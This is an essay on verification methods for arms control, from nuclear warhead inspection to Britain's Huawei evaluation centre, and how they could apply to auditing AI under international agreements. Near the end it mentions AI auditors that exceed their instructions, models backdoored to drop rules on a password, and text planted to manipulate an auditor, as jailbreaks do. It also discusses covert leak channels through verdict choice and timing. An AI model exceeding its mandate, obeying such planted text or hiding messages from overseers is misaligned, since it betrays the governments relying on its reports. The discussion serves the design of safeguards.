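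The AVNG had an open mode, which displayed all the data from an unclassified sample, and a secure mode, which showed only the lights. A successful test in open mode would prove little if the software could detect that the sample was unclassified and give correct answers only then. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* that the designers therefore used two computers. One registered whether the container was secret, and the other did the measuring. Data could pass only from the second to the first, so the measuring computer had to treat every container alike.

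All the plutonium at Sarov was unclassified, although the operators disguised one container to imitate a secret one. Some years earlier, American scientists had used a similar device on a classified plutonium item in front of Russian experts, according to *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts*.

### Britain and Norway trade places

In 2007 Britain and Norway began to study how a country without nuclear weapons could check the dismantling of another country's bombs. For an exercise in Norway in June 2009, they swapped roles. Norwegians played "Torland", a nuclear power taking apart one of its last ten bombs, and British inspectors came from "Luvania". The bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so neither side could learn anything dangerous. Each country had built an information barrier from a joint design. The device showed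 a green or red light and then deleted its data, according to the two countries' paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010).

The barrier worked, but it protected only what was in the container, and the inspectors had to walk through the weapons laboratory to reach it. Torland's guards therefore searched the inspectors with a metal detector, took away their phones and watches, covered sensitive objects and read the inspectors' notes before they left. The hosts still depended on escorts and the inspectors' discretion to protect everything outside the container.

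Britain hosted a second exercise at its Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010. The hosts had orders to put security first and to wait for the inspectors to ask for things. They would not hand over plans of the building or discuss how the bomb container was made. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the Norwegian inspectors could not work out whether there was another way to take material out, or whether their seals would hold. They also suspected that the hosts could fool the radiation detector. An inspector can learn little from a green light without knowing what might be hidden in the walls of the container.

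In 2012 the two countries tried an improved barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, adjusted it, and checked it against standard samples in 2014. The barrier tested only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above a limit. The countries could estimate its error rates in a laboratory, but in 2015 they were still working out how to interpret a result from an unknown object at a working weapons site.

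### A measurement that never records the secret

An information barrier collects the secret and then hides it, so someone who broke into the electronics could read it. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a measurement that would work without collecting the secret. They took the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

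Their method compares each warhead with one that the inspector already trusts. The detectors are glass tubes of gel filled with tiny droplets. When a neutron hits a droplet it may turn into a visible bubble, which stays there, so a tube adds up all the neutrons from several exposures without any electronics. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, had set out the steps in 2013:

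1. The two sides pick a reference warhead at random from a base where warheads are deployed, and the owner presents the warhead to be tested.
2. The owner seals both in containers, and the two sides keep track of them all the way to the inspection site.
3. Both sides agree on a total bubble count, which is roughly what a detector would reach with nothing in the neutron beam.
4. The inspector announces which angles and detector positions she wants.
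5. The owner, who knows the design, works out how many bubbles a genuine warhead would let through to each detector.
6. Out of the inspector's sight, the owner exposes a pair of detectors for each position to enough neutrons to make up the difference, and covers them so that she cannot see these preloads.
7. The inspector decides which detector in each pair goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the other.
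8. The operators fire neutrons through both warheads.
9. The two sides count the bubbles. If the warheads match, every detector shows the agreed total, apart from random noise.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose a genuine warhead adds 6,000 bubbles to one detector and the agreed total is 10,000. The owner secretly preloads the detector with 4,000.

Genuine warhead: 4,000 + 6,000 = 10,000

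Standard deviation: √10,000 = 100

Fake that adds 5,400: 4,000 + 5,400 = 9,400

Shortfall: (10,000 − 9,400) ÷ 100 = 6 standard deviations

A genuine warhead would fall that far short by chance only about once in a billion measurements. When the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees a number close to 10,000, the total she already expected. She cannot work back to 6,000 because she never sees the preload.

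The number of preloaded bubbles must also vary randomly, as a real neutron count does. Neutron counts scatter by about the square root of their average, so the 6,000 bubbles from the warhead have a standard deviation of about 77. If the owner preloaded exactly 4,000 bubbles every time, the totals would scatter by 77 instead of 100, and an inspector who repeated the measurement often enough could calculate the 6,000 from the scatter. A preload made with real neutrons varies by about 63, which brings the standard deviation of the total to 100. The preloaded bubbles must also look exactly like the new ones, or the inspector could count them separately.

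### Cheating with the preload

An owner with a fake could preload 4,600 instead of 4,000 to bring the fake's total to 10,000. But the inspector chooses where each detector goes. If the owner prepares one detector with 4,600 for the fake and one with 4,000 for the reference warhead, the inspector has an even chance of swapping them. The reference would then show 10,600 and the fake 9,400, both far outside the normal range. Preloading 4,600 in both detectors would be worse for the owner, because the reference warhead would fail every time.

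Over five rounds, the owner's chance of guessing right every time is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95%. The odds for one round change with more warheads. Philippe and colleagues consider an owner who presents nine fakes beside one genuine reference, with preloads to match. The one honest preload has a 1 in 10 chance of being paired with the reference. If the inspector has a 10% chance of missing a mismatch, the owner escapes detection 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of the time, and less than 4% of the time if the inspector repeats the test.

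An owner who cheats also reveals secret information, because the inspector can learn from a total of 9,400 something about how the fake differs from a real warhead. The drawback is that an honest owner can reveal a little too. Two genuine warheads may have slight manufacturing differences, which would show up in the counts. Glaser and colleagues suggest that the owner could shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector might learn that there was a difference but not where it was.

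The method works only if the reference warhead is real, because the counts show only that the objects match. Ten identical fakes would all pass. It is sensible to take the reference from a deployed missile, since a state that fills its missiles with fakes weakens its own deterrent. But the inspectors must then be sure that nobody swaps it on the way to the test or between inspections. That requires seals, cameras and escorts, which bring back many of the problems of the British and Norwegian exercises.

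### Steel and aluminium cubes

Glaser and colleagues had first tested the idea in computer simulations, where the fakes were standard test objects with the tungsten rings replaced by lead. With 60 to 65 detectors, the test missed fewer than 1% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 5% of the genuine objects, which an inspector would then test again.

In a 2016 experiment with real neutrons at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, Philippe and colleagues arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a hood to stand in for a warhead, and placed seven preloaded detectors behind them. They ran each test ten times to reach about 1,200 bubbles per detector. When the pattern of cubes matched the reference, the counts looked like random noise around the agreed total. When they reversed the pattern, or added or removed a steel cube, the difference was clear.

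The fourth fake was harder to catch. It had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, and a genuine object would have produced a result at least that unusual about 13 times in 1,000. The two sides might accept that as proof of a fake or insist on more measurements. The experiment shows that the physics works on simple shapes. But it used one neutron energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material, and a state trying to pass off a fake warhead would choose something much closer to the original than an arrangement of cubes.

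### Who could have altered the device?

Each of these instruments is useless if the other side has tampered with it. The warhead's owner fears a hidden transmitter or memory chip, which is reasonable after the reports of antennas in UNSCOM's camera relays. The inspector fears a device that shows a pass whatever is inside it. Specialists call the owner's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. Each check tends to undo the other, because whoever was last alone with the device could have changed it.

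The Trilateral Initiative ran into this problem. Mayhew explains that if the IAEA had supplied the equipment, the Americans and Russians would have examined it using secret methods, and might have rejected it without explanation or never returned it. If they had approved it, the IAEA would have had to make sure they had not altered it. Letting the owner supply and run the equipment protects the secrets better, but *Random selection as a confidence building tool*, a paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, points out that inspectors then have trouble trusting the data.

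The three parties decided to design, build and test the equipment together. The Americans at Sarov had reviewed the AVNG's plans and test results for years and recognised its components. Its designers had also used simple modules with one function each, which makes an unexpected part easier to spot. But a drawing shows inspectors only what should be inside the equipment. Thron and colleagues, who include people from both sides of the project, say such checks will not generally give absolute confidence.

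In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron propose making several copies of the measurement system. Once the owner is satisfied that none of them can leak secrets, the inspectors choose one for the inspection and another to take to their own laboratory. The two sides lock the rest away under joint seals as spares, and test the chosen one together before using it. The inspectors can cut up the copy they take, because it has never been near a warhead and nobody needs it to work again.

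Suppose there are ten copies and the owner has secretly altered five. The chance that the inspectors use an altered copy and take home a sound one is 5/10 × 5/9, or 28%, which is the best the owner can do. If they take home three copies, the owner's best chance falls to about 13%, achieved by altering two. These odds assume that the inspectors always recognise an altered copy when they take it apart. If every copy contains the same doctored chip and their laboratory cannot detect it, they could dismantle all ten and still miss it. Random choice also doesn't help if someone can reach the chosen device overnight, between selection and inspection.

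Bubble detectors make this easier. Inspectors can take home some of the owner's detectors before the inspection, and afterwards they can squeeze the bubbles out of a used one and expose it again to see whether it still works. But Philippe and colleagues assume that inspectors can only count bubbles. Neutrons make whatever they hit slightly radioactive, and inspectors who could measure that radioactivity might be able to work out the preload.

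An electronic barrier is harder to check after use. In the British and Norwegian design, inspectors could examine every module after the inspection except the data processor, which had handled the secret measurements and also decided which light came on.

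## What AI auditors would see and how their knowledge could be confined

Inspectors use each of the warhead instruments to answer a narrow question about one object. Verifying an agreement on artificial intelligence would require information about buildings, chips, records, software and finished models, and some of that information would reveal far more than the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one rule that states might want. Developers would have to test whether each powerful new model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. To check this, someone must establish which model the developer trained, what went into it and how it scored, which is most of what the developer wants to hide.

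### What each check would expose

Developers train a leading model by running a program on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. This produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers may also have algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods of building or training AI. A thief needs a cable or a disk to take the weights, but can memorise an algorithmic secret and repeat it later.

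| What auditors examine | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|
| Chip counts and building layout | How much computing power the state has, and where |
| Logs of chip use, power and network traffic | When training runs happen, how long they last and where the bottlenecks are |
| Training plans | What the developer means to build next, and how |
| Code | Algorithmic secrets |
| Training and user data | Personal, commercial or military information |
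| Model weights | The model itself |
| Test results | What the model can do and where its safeguards fail |

Baker and colleagues consider a list of the chips a state owns much less sensitive than a record of how it uses them, because the usage record contains the weights and algorithms. They concede that an enemy could use the list to choose targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. That comparison should reassure a state that can retaliate. But Iran could not deter attacks on enrichment plants it had opened to inspectors, so a weaker state might reasonably object even to disclosing where its chips are.

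Even short test results can be harmful to disclose. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that some kinds of verification could uncover properties of a model that its developers did not know about. If the auditor reports such a discovery to a rival government, the inspection has helped the rival advance. A way around a model's safeguards is also a method of attack, and an auditor who finds one may be able to describe it in a single sentence.

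The verifying state also has secrets to protect. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous questions, and a developer who sees them beforehand can train the model to pass. The tester therefore wants to hide the test from the inspected state, which already wants to hide its model from the tester.

### Walking through a data centre

An inspector walking through a data centre would learn little beyond what she came to check, which is the layout of the building, the number and type of chips and the cables between them. She cannot read code or weights by looking at the machine that holds them. Inspectors under the INF Treaty worked around missiles, a much more sensitive setting, and the two governments still agreed on rules for them.

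This reasoning holds only if the building contains nothing else worth seeing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore advise states to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. The reasoning also holds only if the inspector brings no equipment. UNSCOM's camera relays reportedly contained hidden antennas, and a sensor left in a server hall could collect far more than a visitor. Baker and colleagues suggest vetting monitoring devices jointly and dismantling some at random, much as with the warhead instruments, and physically limiting what the devices can transmit.

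Inspectors could not look at every chip regularly. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, shipped nearly four million chips for data centres in 2023. Inspectors could instead count the chips in a building once, install cameras and return to check random samples.

They might also be able to tell from the cables whether anyone could be training a large model. During training, groups of chips constantly exchange adjustments to the weights. A model that is only answering questions needs to take in and send out text, which is tiny by comparison. Scher and Thiergart worked out the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, using groups of 128 chips:

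Traffic per group in ordinary training: 131 gigabytes a second

Traffic per group when answering questions: 85 kilobytes a second

Training an AI model needs about 1.5 million times as much network traffic as sending text. Someone cheating could use methods that reduce the traffic, so the calculation assumes a 10,000-fold saving, which leaves training needing about 13 megabytes a second. If the cables carried only 125 kilobytes a second, training would still take roughly a hundred times as long even with that saving, while text could get through. An inspector could check the cables and switches without seeing any code.

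The same limit would slow down a thief, who would need about 75 days to copy that model's weights out of the group at 125 kilobytes a second. The operator would need just as long to load them, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Somebody would have to guard that switch. Scher and Thiergart offer these figures as an illustration and expect that negotiators would have to revise them as methods of training across slow connections improve.

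Logs of what the chips do are harder to share. According to Daley, a monitor who sees how busy the chips are and how data moves between them could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. The monitor could also learn how a leading laboratory organises its training.

### A controlled facility for reading secrets

A person or a program has to examine the plan, the code or the model to determine whether a model is dangerous or a training plan breaks a rule, because cables cannot show this.

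A technology called Confidential Computing might allow this without either side seeing the other's secrets. The two governments first read and approve a testing program. The inspected state then supplies its model and the verifying state supplies its test questions, both encrypted so that only the approved program can decrypt them. The chip runs the program and signs the result, so both governments know which program produced it. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the developer Anthropic.

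They doubt that today's chips could withstand a hostile state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its protections and those of its competitor AMD. A government could also tamper with the chips directly if it had them in its building.

Researchers have proposed a controlled facility that would address some of this and could also admit a human assessor, who would examine code, data or models and judge compliance. It would be a data centre in a neutral place, where both governments check the hardware, the staff and the physical security. The governments could disconnect it from all outside networks if nobody needs a quick answer. Automated tests would run first. An assessor would step in when a test gives a worrying result, when the verifying state challenges a declaration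 or when nobody has yet written a suitable test. She would ask to see a particular part of the material, or a statistic calculated from it, and the inspected state would have to approve what she sees. She would then send both governments one bit, meaning compliant or not compliant, perhaps just by raising a flag that observers can see from far outside the fence.

Baker and colleagues describe a way for two rivals to guard such a place together. The verifying state supplies and runs the computers, so it can trust the results. People the inspected state trusts control an outer room around the computers. They block stray wires and radio signals, monitor the operators' screens and search everyone who leaves. Someone could still bribe a guard, but the inspected state already runs that risk in its own data centres.

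The choice of country matters because the host could seize the building. If the agreement collapsed with a rival's weights inside, the host might get them. The two governments also need a way to monitor the disconnected facility, but any camera feed that leaves the building could leak information.

The inspected state's right to approve each request is much like Iran's right to refuse inspectors. The state could keep refusing the pages that matter, and an assessor who can only say yes or no could not report this. A third signal meaning "I could not tell" would solve that while revealing very little more. Making a verdict persuasive without reasons would be harder. The OPCW struggled to defend its Douma report when it could not name its witnesses or experts, and an AI assessor who reported a violation could give no reasons at all.

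Nobody can wipe an assessor's memory, either. The proposal suggests banning her afterwards from working for any government or leading AI company for some years. That would stop a rival from hiring her, but not from questioning her, as Butler assumed governments did with UNSCOM's inspectors.

At the extreme, assessors would live and work for years in isolated places that the inspected state had checked. Even the proposal's supporters think this would be unworkable in most cases. They would reserve it for a dispute that might otherwise destroy an important agreement, and use only volunteers. An assessor could read the most sensitive material early in her term and then do routine work, staying useful while the secrets aged. Her seclusion would only have to last until the rival could no longer gain much from what she knew, but nobody could say in advance how long that would take.

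### How much a yes or no can carry

To see what the one-bit report protects, suppose an assessor makes 1,000 judgments a year about a developer whose best model has a trillion 8-bit weights.

1,000 judgments × 1 bit = 1,000 bits = 125 bytes

1 trillion weights × 8 bits = 8 trillion bits = 1 terabyte

8 trillion bits ÷ 1,000 bits a year = 8 billion years

A thief might need only a rougher copy. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that a thief could compress a model to about one bit per weight and repair the damage by retraining it. Smuggling out even that smaller copy through the assessor's reports would take a billion years. The weights are safe from this channel, although someone could still steal them another way.

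An algorithmic secret is much smaller. An 80-word paragraph has about 480 characters, and a good compression program can store English in roughly two bits per character.

480 characters × 2 bits = 960 bits

A corrupt assessor could therefore spell out the whole paragraph in one year's verdicts, but about half of them would then be accusations, and someone would notice. If she falsified only 10 of the 1,000, she could choose which ten in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways, so her choice would carry about 78 bits, or about ten bytes. The timing of her reports could also carry a message, so the facility should release them on a fixed schedule.

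But the auditor does not need the signal, because she can memorise 80 words and repeat them after she leaves. The one-bit report restricts what leaves the facility only while she is working. After that, only seclusion, loyalty or fear of punishment can keep her from talking.

Honest answers that keep to the one-bit rule can also leak secrets if the verifying state chooses the questions. Suppose a developer wants to hide a number between 1 and 1,024, such as how many thousand chips it used for a training run. The verifying state asks whether the number is above 512. If the answer is no, it asks whether the number is above 256. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers reveal the number exactly (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Twenty well-chosen questions about the code could pick out one possible design from about a million.

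The obvious defence is to list the questions assessors may ask in the agreement. If the rule sets a limit of 500,000 chips, the assessor may ask only about that limit. An honest developer well below it then reveals very little by passing. Baker and colleagues add that the testing program could let the verifying state run a model without reading individual weights. If the inspected state knows the tests in advance, it can also estimate the results and check that no other information leaves with them.

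This predictability also helps a cheat, who can prepare for tests he knows about. The two governments could agree on a large set of questions and draw a few at random for each inspection. They could also cap the total number of answers. Both measures would make an honest state safer, but an assessor who found something unforeseen would need permission to ask about it.

### Programs, people and AI auditors

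Baker and colleagues compare three kinds of auditor. One is a fixed program, which follows instructions that both governments can read in advance. It can examine a terabyte of weights without getting tired, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards. But its programmers have to foresee every way of cheating, and it would probably miss the equivalent of Iran's altered centrifuges.

A human auditor can follow up an odd result with a new test, but only if she sees that result, and she learns something about the secret from every intermediate result she sees. Baker and colleagues treat how much auditors learn as a matter of degree. Negotiators could allow them a single verdict, a fixed amount of extra information, or unlimited access.

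Human auditors are also most useful for the material that is hardest to keep confidential once they have seen it. Nobody can read a trillion numbers, so a person who examines a model's weights depends almost entirely on her software. She can read a plan of a few pages and judge whether it makes sense, but she can also remember it much more easily than the weights.

AI auditors might combine the advantages of the other two, since they could design new tests during an audit and have their memory erased afterwards. Scher and Thiergart imagine an "evaluations bot" that rival states build together. It would get direct access to a model's weights, retrain the model, run repeated experiments and report only a result that revealed no secrets. In 2024 they estimated that AI systems could do this kind of work within one to four years.

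They also explain why governments might not trust an AI auditor. A more capable system may be harder to trust, and a developer can train a model to drop its rules when it receives a certain password. If two rivals build an auditor together, each will worry that the other has hidden such a password in it. The inspected state could also plant text in its own code or data to manipulate the auditor, as users manipulate chatbots into giving forbidden answers. Erasing the auditor's memory would not retrieve information it had already sent, and the inspected state would have to trust the hardware to erase everything.

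An AI auditor might also exceed its instructions. MIRI's *Summary*, the research institute's March 2026 digest of work it published by Scher and Thiergart, says that AI systems "can still badly misbehave" despite their instructions. Several AI agents did exceed their instructions in 2026. If an auditor did so in a facility that held a rival's weights, the rival would have good reason to treat it as a spy, whatever the cause.

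For the next few years, the safest arrangement is probably fixed programs for routine checks and a few people for the exceptions. An AI auditor could first work on models that are not secret, where both governments could see whether it kept to its task. A good record there would be useful evidence, although behavior triggered by a hidden password might not appear until the auditor encountered something worth stealing.

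### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Inspectors could learn a lot by combining many small pieces of information. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let a joint body check records from the chips. Even if the records contain only totals, a long series of them could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Patterns of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst who combined the records with satellite pictures, electricity use and job advertisements might work out when the next model was due. The rival country could also keep the records and reanalyze them later with better AI.

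Daley therefore wants any monitoring system to have what he calls filterability. The system must use both its technology and its institutions to separate the answer about compliance from everything else. The inspected state must be able to check what the monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told. Before anyone relies on the system, designers should test how much it leaks when someone repeats a query many times or combines the answers with other data.

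The older inspectorates would have failed this test. Neither Iraq nor UNSCOM could find out what the NSA kept from the scanners, and Iran cannot check who has read the IAEA's files. But Daley does not claim that AI monitoring would pass either. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, and says nobody has shown that a whole system could resist a hostile state. Filterability also covers only what the monitors handle, so a government's own spies and satellites would carry on as before.

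He also argues that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement less likely. If a state fears what a rival's analysts could infer, it will release less data. The rival is then less certain about compliance and looks for better analysis or more access. Either would increase the first state's fear, and politicians who dislike the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand still more.

Coe and Vaynman's model implies that Daley is right only when a better instrument does more to expose the inspected state than to catch cheating. A camera that reads the serial numbers on chips more reliably would probably help. A system that could reconstruct a training method from electricity readings might well do harm, even if it was very good at catching cheats. Daley argues from the two sides' incentives and gives no case in which a better sensor ended a negotiation.

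States have sometimes dealt with this by agreeing to use weaker instruments. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly over each other's territory, aircraft may carry only certified sensors of a set resolution, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* notes. Negotiators could similarly limit how often an AI monitor takes a reading or how finely it measures power. Analysis is harder to limit than sensors, though, because a government can improve its analysis software in secret.

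### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain has long experience of letting outsiders read a foreign company's secret software. Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, supplied equipment for British phone and broadband networks, and the British government worried about relying on Chinese equipment. Under an arrangement with the government, Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Reviewers there searched Huawei's products and their source code (the program as its engineers wrote it) for weaknesses an attacker could use.

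Huawei's British subsidiary owned the centre and Huawei paid for it, but the staff were security experts independent of the parent company, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. The British state controlled who could work there. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) states that all staff had to pass Developed Vetting, which is mandatory for members of Britain's intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, sponsored their clearances. New recruits worked under escort during vetting, which typically took six months.

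The board that wrote this report had supervised the centre since 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as his deputy. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and they had no major concerns for 2019. A UK Government review had also recommended formal rules on how quickly Huawei must supply equipment and code, which until then had been handled informally.

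The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019. That year they completed 42 evaluations of single products and four of larger systems in operators' networks. The NCSC judged them highly competent, and they found "serious and systematic defects" in the way Huawei wrote and secured its software. The board did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese state. Li and Soo's *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws, rules out Chinese state* reported the same of the previous year's findings. Sloppy engineering can still leave openings for any attacker.

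The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident as the reviewers learned more. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, which covers 2014–15, the board was satisfied that the centre's work had dealt sufficiently with the risks to national security. For 2017–18 and later years, it gave "only limited assurance".

Part of the reason was that the reviewers could not be sure they had read the right software. Phone networks run a compiled version of the program, the binary, which people cannot easily read. The centre held the source code and needed to show that it produced the same binary that British operators had installed. The NCSC wanted this proof for every product in use, according to the board, which was quoted by Commsrisk, a website about risks in telecommunications. But Capacity Media reported that when the reviewers studied four products in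 depth, they could not reproduce the binaries, partly because the code changed during and after development. The centre and Huawei's engineers later solved the problem for one of the four.

The other reason was that Huawei was slow to fix what the reviewers found. In its 2020 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board called the progress limited and said it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei would complete its programme of improvements. According to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*, a later report found "no overall improvement" in three years. The inspection itself worked fairly well, because skilled people got access and reported bad news about the company that paid for them, but their access and skill could not make the products safe.

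Huawei had secrets at risk too, and the arrangement protected them less clearly. The Shape of Code's blog post *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019) questions why people need such a high clearance to review code that is not especially secret, and suggests that GCHQ might be using the flaws they find to spy on Huawei's customers. The post offers no evidence, and the clearance has an innocent explanation, since the work concerned Britain's critical networks. But the chairman of the oversight board also sat on the board of GCHQ, an intelligence agency, and GCHQ learned about weaknesses in equipment that Huawei sold abroad. Vetting gave Britain a reason to trust the reviewers, but it gave Huawei no comparable assurance about what Britain would do with their findings.

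Huawei had a strong commercial reason to accept this, because the centre helped it keep selling in Britain. A government with a secret military model would have no such sales to protect, and it would have much more to lose if a reviewer's notes reached a rival's intelligence service.

AI auditors would also have to show that the model they examined was the one in use. Developers often change a model between outside testing and release, as Scher and Thiergart point out. This problem is easier in one respect than it was in Banbury, because a computer can reduce a model's weights to a hash, a short string of characters that changes if any of the weights change. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash. An auditor could record the hash of the model she tested and compare it with the hash that the developer's chips report when running the released version.

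A match is good evidence only if the chips report accurately, so the auditor would again have to trust hardware that the inspected state may have altered. A match also provides no evidence about chips the state has not declared. A government could submit one model for testing, run it on every chip in its declared data centres, and keep a more dangerous one somewhere else.

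## Who would employ AI auditors and who could reject them

Guards, sealed computers and yes-or-no reports limit what information an AI auditor can take out of a facility. They don't stop her employer from sending her only to a rival's companies, withholding her report or dismissing her for writing it. Iran rejected IAEA inspectors by name, UNMOVIC put its staff on UN contracts to reduce their governments' control over them, and the United States got the head of the OPCW removed in under two months. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to decide who pays auditors, who appoints and dismisses them, whether an inspected state may reject individual auditors, and who reads the findings.

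### Who has done the inspecting so far

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares 99 verification mechanisms, or agreed ways of checking compliance, from 1959 to 2015, using a database of arms control agreements kept by Uppsala University in Sweden. In bilateral treaties, 95% of the mechanisms relied on the parties' own inspectors, while 47.4% of those in multilateral treaties relied on an institution's inspectors.

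*Who Watches?*, by a second team from the same event (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), reports that the governments party to each treaty inspected each other under 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms and 53% of the multilateral ones. A body created by the treaty handled 26% of the multilateral mechanisms, and an existing outside body handled the other 21%.

The first team says the 99 mechanisms come from 33 treaties, and the second says 31 agreements. The discrepancy does not affect the percentages, because both teams counted mechanisms rather than treaties. This also means that a treaty with a dozen mechanisms counts twelve times as much as a treaty with one, so a few detailed agreements between Washington and Moscow could account for much of the bilateral figure.

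Convenience may explain most of the pattern. Two states can easily inspect each other, but the OPCW's 193 members would form 18,528 pairs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make this point themselves, and add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political, though their data do not test this. Iran and Syria have both dismissed such findings easily.

Institutions do seem to get the most adversarial inspections. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions ran nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, which a state demands when it suspects a violation. Institutions ran only about 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall, so roughly 43% of theirs allowed challenges, compared with 5% of those the parties ran themselves. Chennery and colleagues conclude that institutional credibility matters when the parties are adversaries, which is plausible. But the right to demand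 an inspection does little good if no state dares to use it, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to challenge a suspect that a great power protects.

None of these counts measure whether anybody trusted the inspectors. The OPCW's entries in such a database would be the same if José Bustani had served his full term as director-general, and so would a treaty's entry if someone found an antenna in the inspectors' equipment.

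In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues tried to measure the strength of verification by giving 31 agreements a score out of 100. The score was based on six features, including how deep inspectors' access went and whether inspections happened automatically. START I scored 59, the INF Treaty 54 and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal 49, but the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed verification system, scored 19. The paper attributes the high scores mainly to politics. Washington and Moscow had equal reason and equal ability to demand rigorous checks, whereas multilateral treaties had weaker checks even for equally dangerous weapons.

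The Iran deal fits this explanation badly, because the parties were far from equal and the inspectors came from the IAEA. The ranking also depends on the weights Wan and colleagues chose. They weighted the inspectors' independence less than the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, so a high score is weak evidence on whether independent inspectors do a better job. For AI, they expect governments to settle for reporting rules and agreed triggers, because deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to justify.

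### An inspectorate that needs no accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty. It would resemble the OPCW as an institution, especially in how it deals with industry. Most of its monitoring would be continuous and remote, using data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and whatever developers chose to report. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and other sites when a state asked or the data looked wrong.

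Their main idea for keeping politics out is to have certain readings trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another. This would address Iran's complaint about resolutions sponsored by a government that had bombed it.

But with a trigger, the argument becomes about who sets it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inspectorate checks each of 500 data centres monthly and 1% of the checks on honest operators raise a false alarm.

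500 × 12 × 1% = 60 false alarms a year

If the inspectorate has enough staff for only 30 visits, an official must decide which alarms to ignore, and a state that gets more than its share of visits will suspect a motive. Choosing the 30 by lot would remove that suspicion, but inspectors would miss some real violations.

AI inspectors would also have to make more debatable judgments than chemical weapons inspectors. Sarin is either present or absent, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change every six to 24 months, so the inspection rules would need constant revision, and each revision would give governments another chance to bias them in their favor.

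The proposal leaves the staffing of the new body for later work, so it does not settle who would pay the auditors or whether a state could refuse one. If the body copied the OPCW's constitution, the member states would jointly appoint its head, and a large contributor could press them to dismiss that person, as the United States did with Bustani. The treaty could guard against this by requiring an independent hearing before a dismissal takes effect.

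### Two governments in charge

The fullest set of rules comes from MIRI, the research institute whose researchers also proposed the "evaluations bot". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from inspectors representing the United States and China, and inspectors for both countries would have to be present at the site.

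An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. They would set and pay for the budget and appoint the director-general of a technical body to a four-year term, renewable once. They could also recall the director-general.

The Council could act only by consensus, so Washington could not remove the director-general without Beijing's agreement. This would give him better protection than Bustani had. But either government could refuse to renew his term, and he would know from his first day that he needed both. Each could also veto any decision of his technical body. He would probably not favour one superpower over the other, but he would have good reason to avoid annoying either.

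Other countries would have much less protection. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show its code and data to the technical body, and either American or Chinese inspectors could withhold approval or demand changes. Under the draft, inspectors would check that the code uses only approved methods, but a government could easily use its inspectors' power to block or change a project to hold back a competitor.

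Both the inspected state and the state that requested a challenge inspection would have to approve the team's members. The technical body would help keep lists of approved inspectors, and the inspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours. The article sets no limit on refusals, so a state could reject the most knowledgeable inspectors, as Iran did in 2023. Lists agreed in advance would help only if states could not remove names from them once a dispute had begun.

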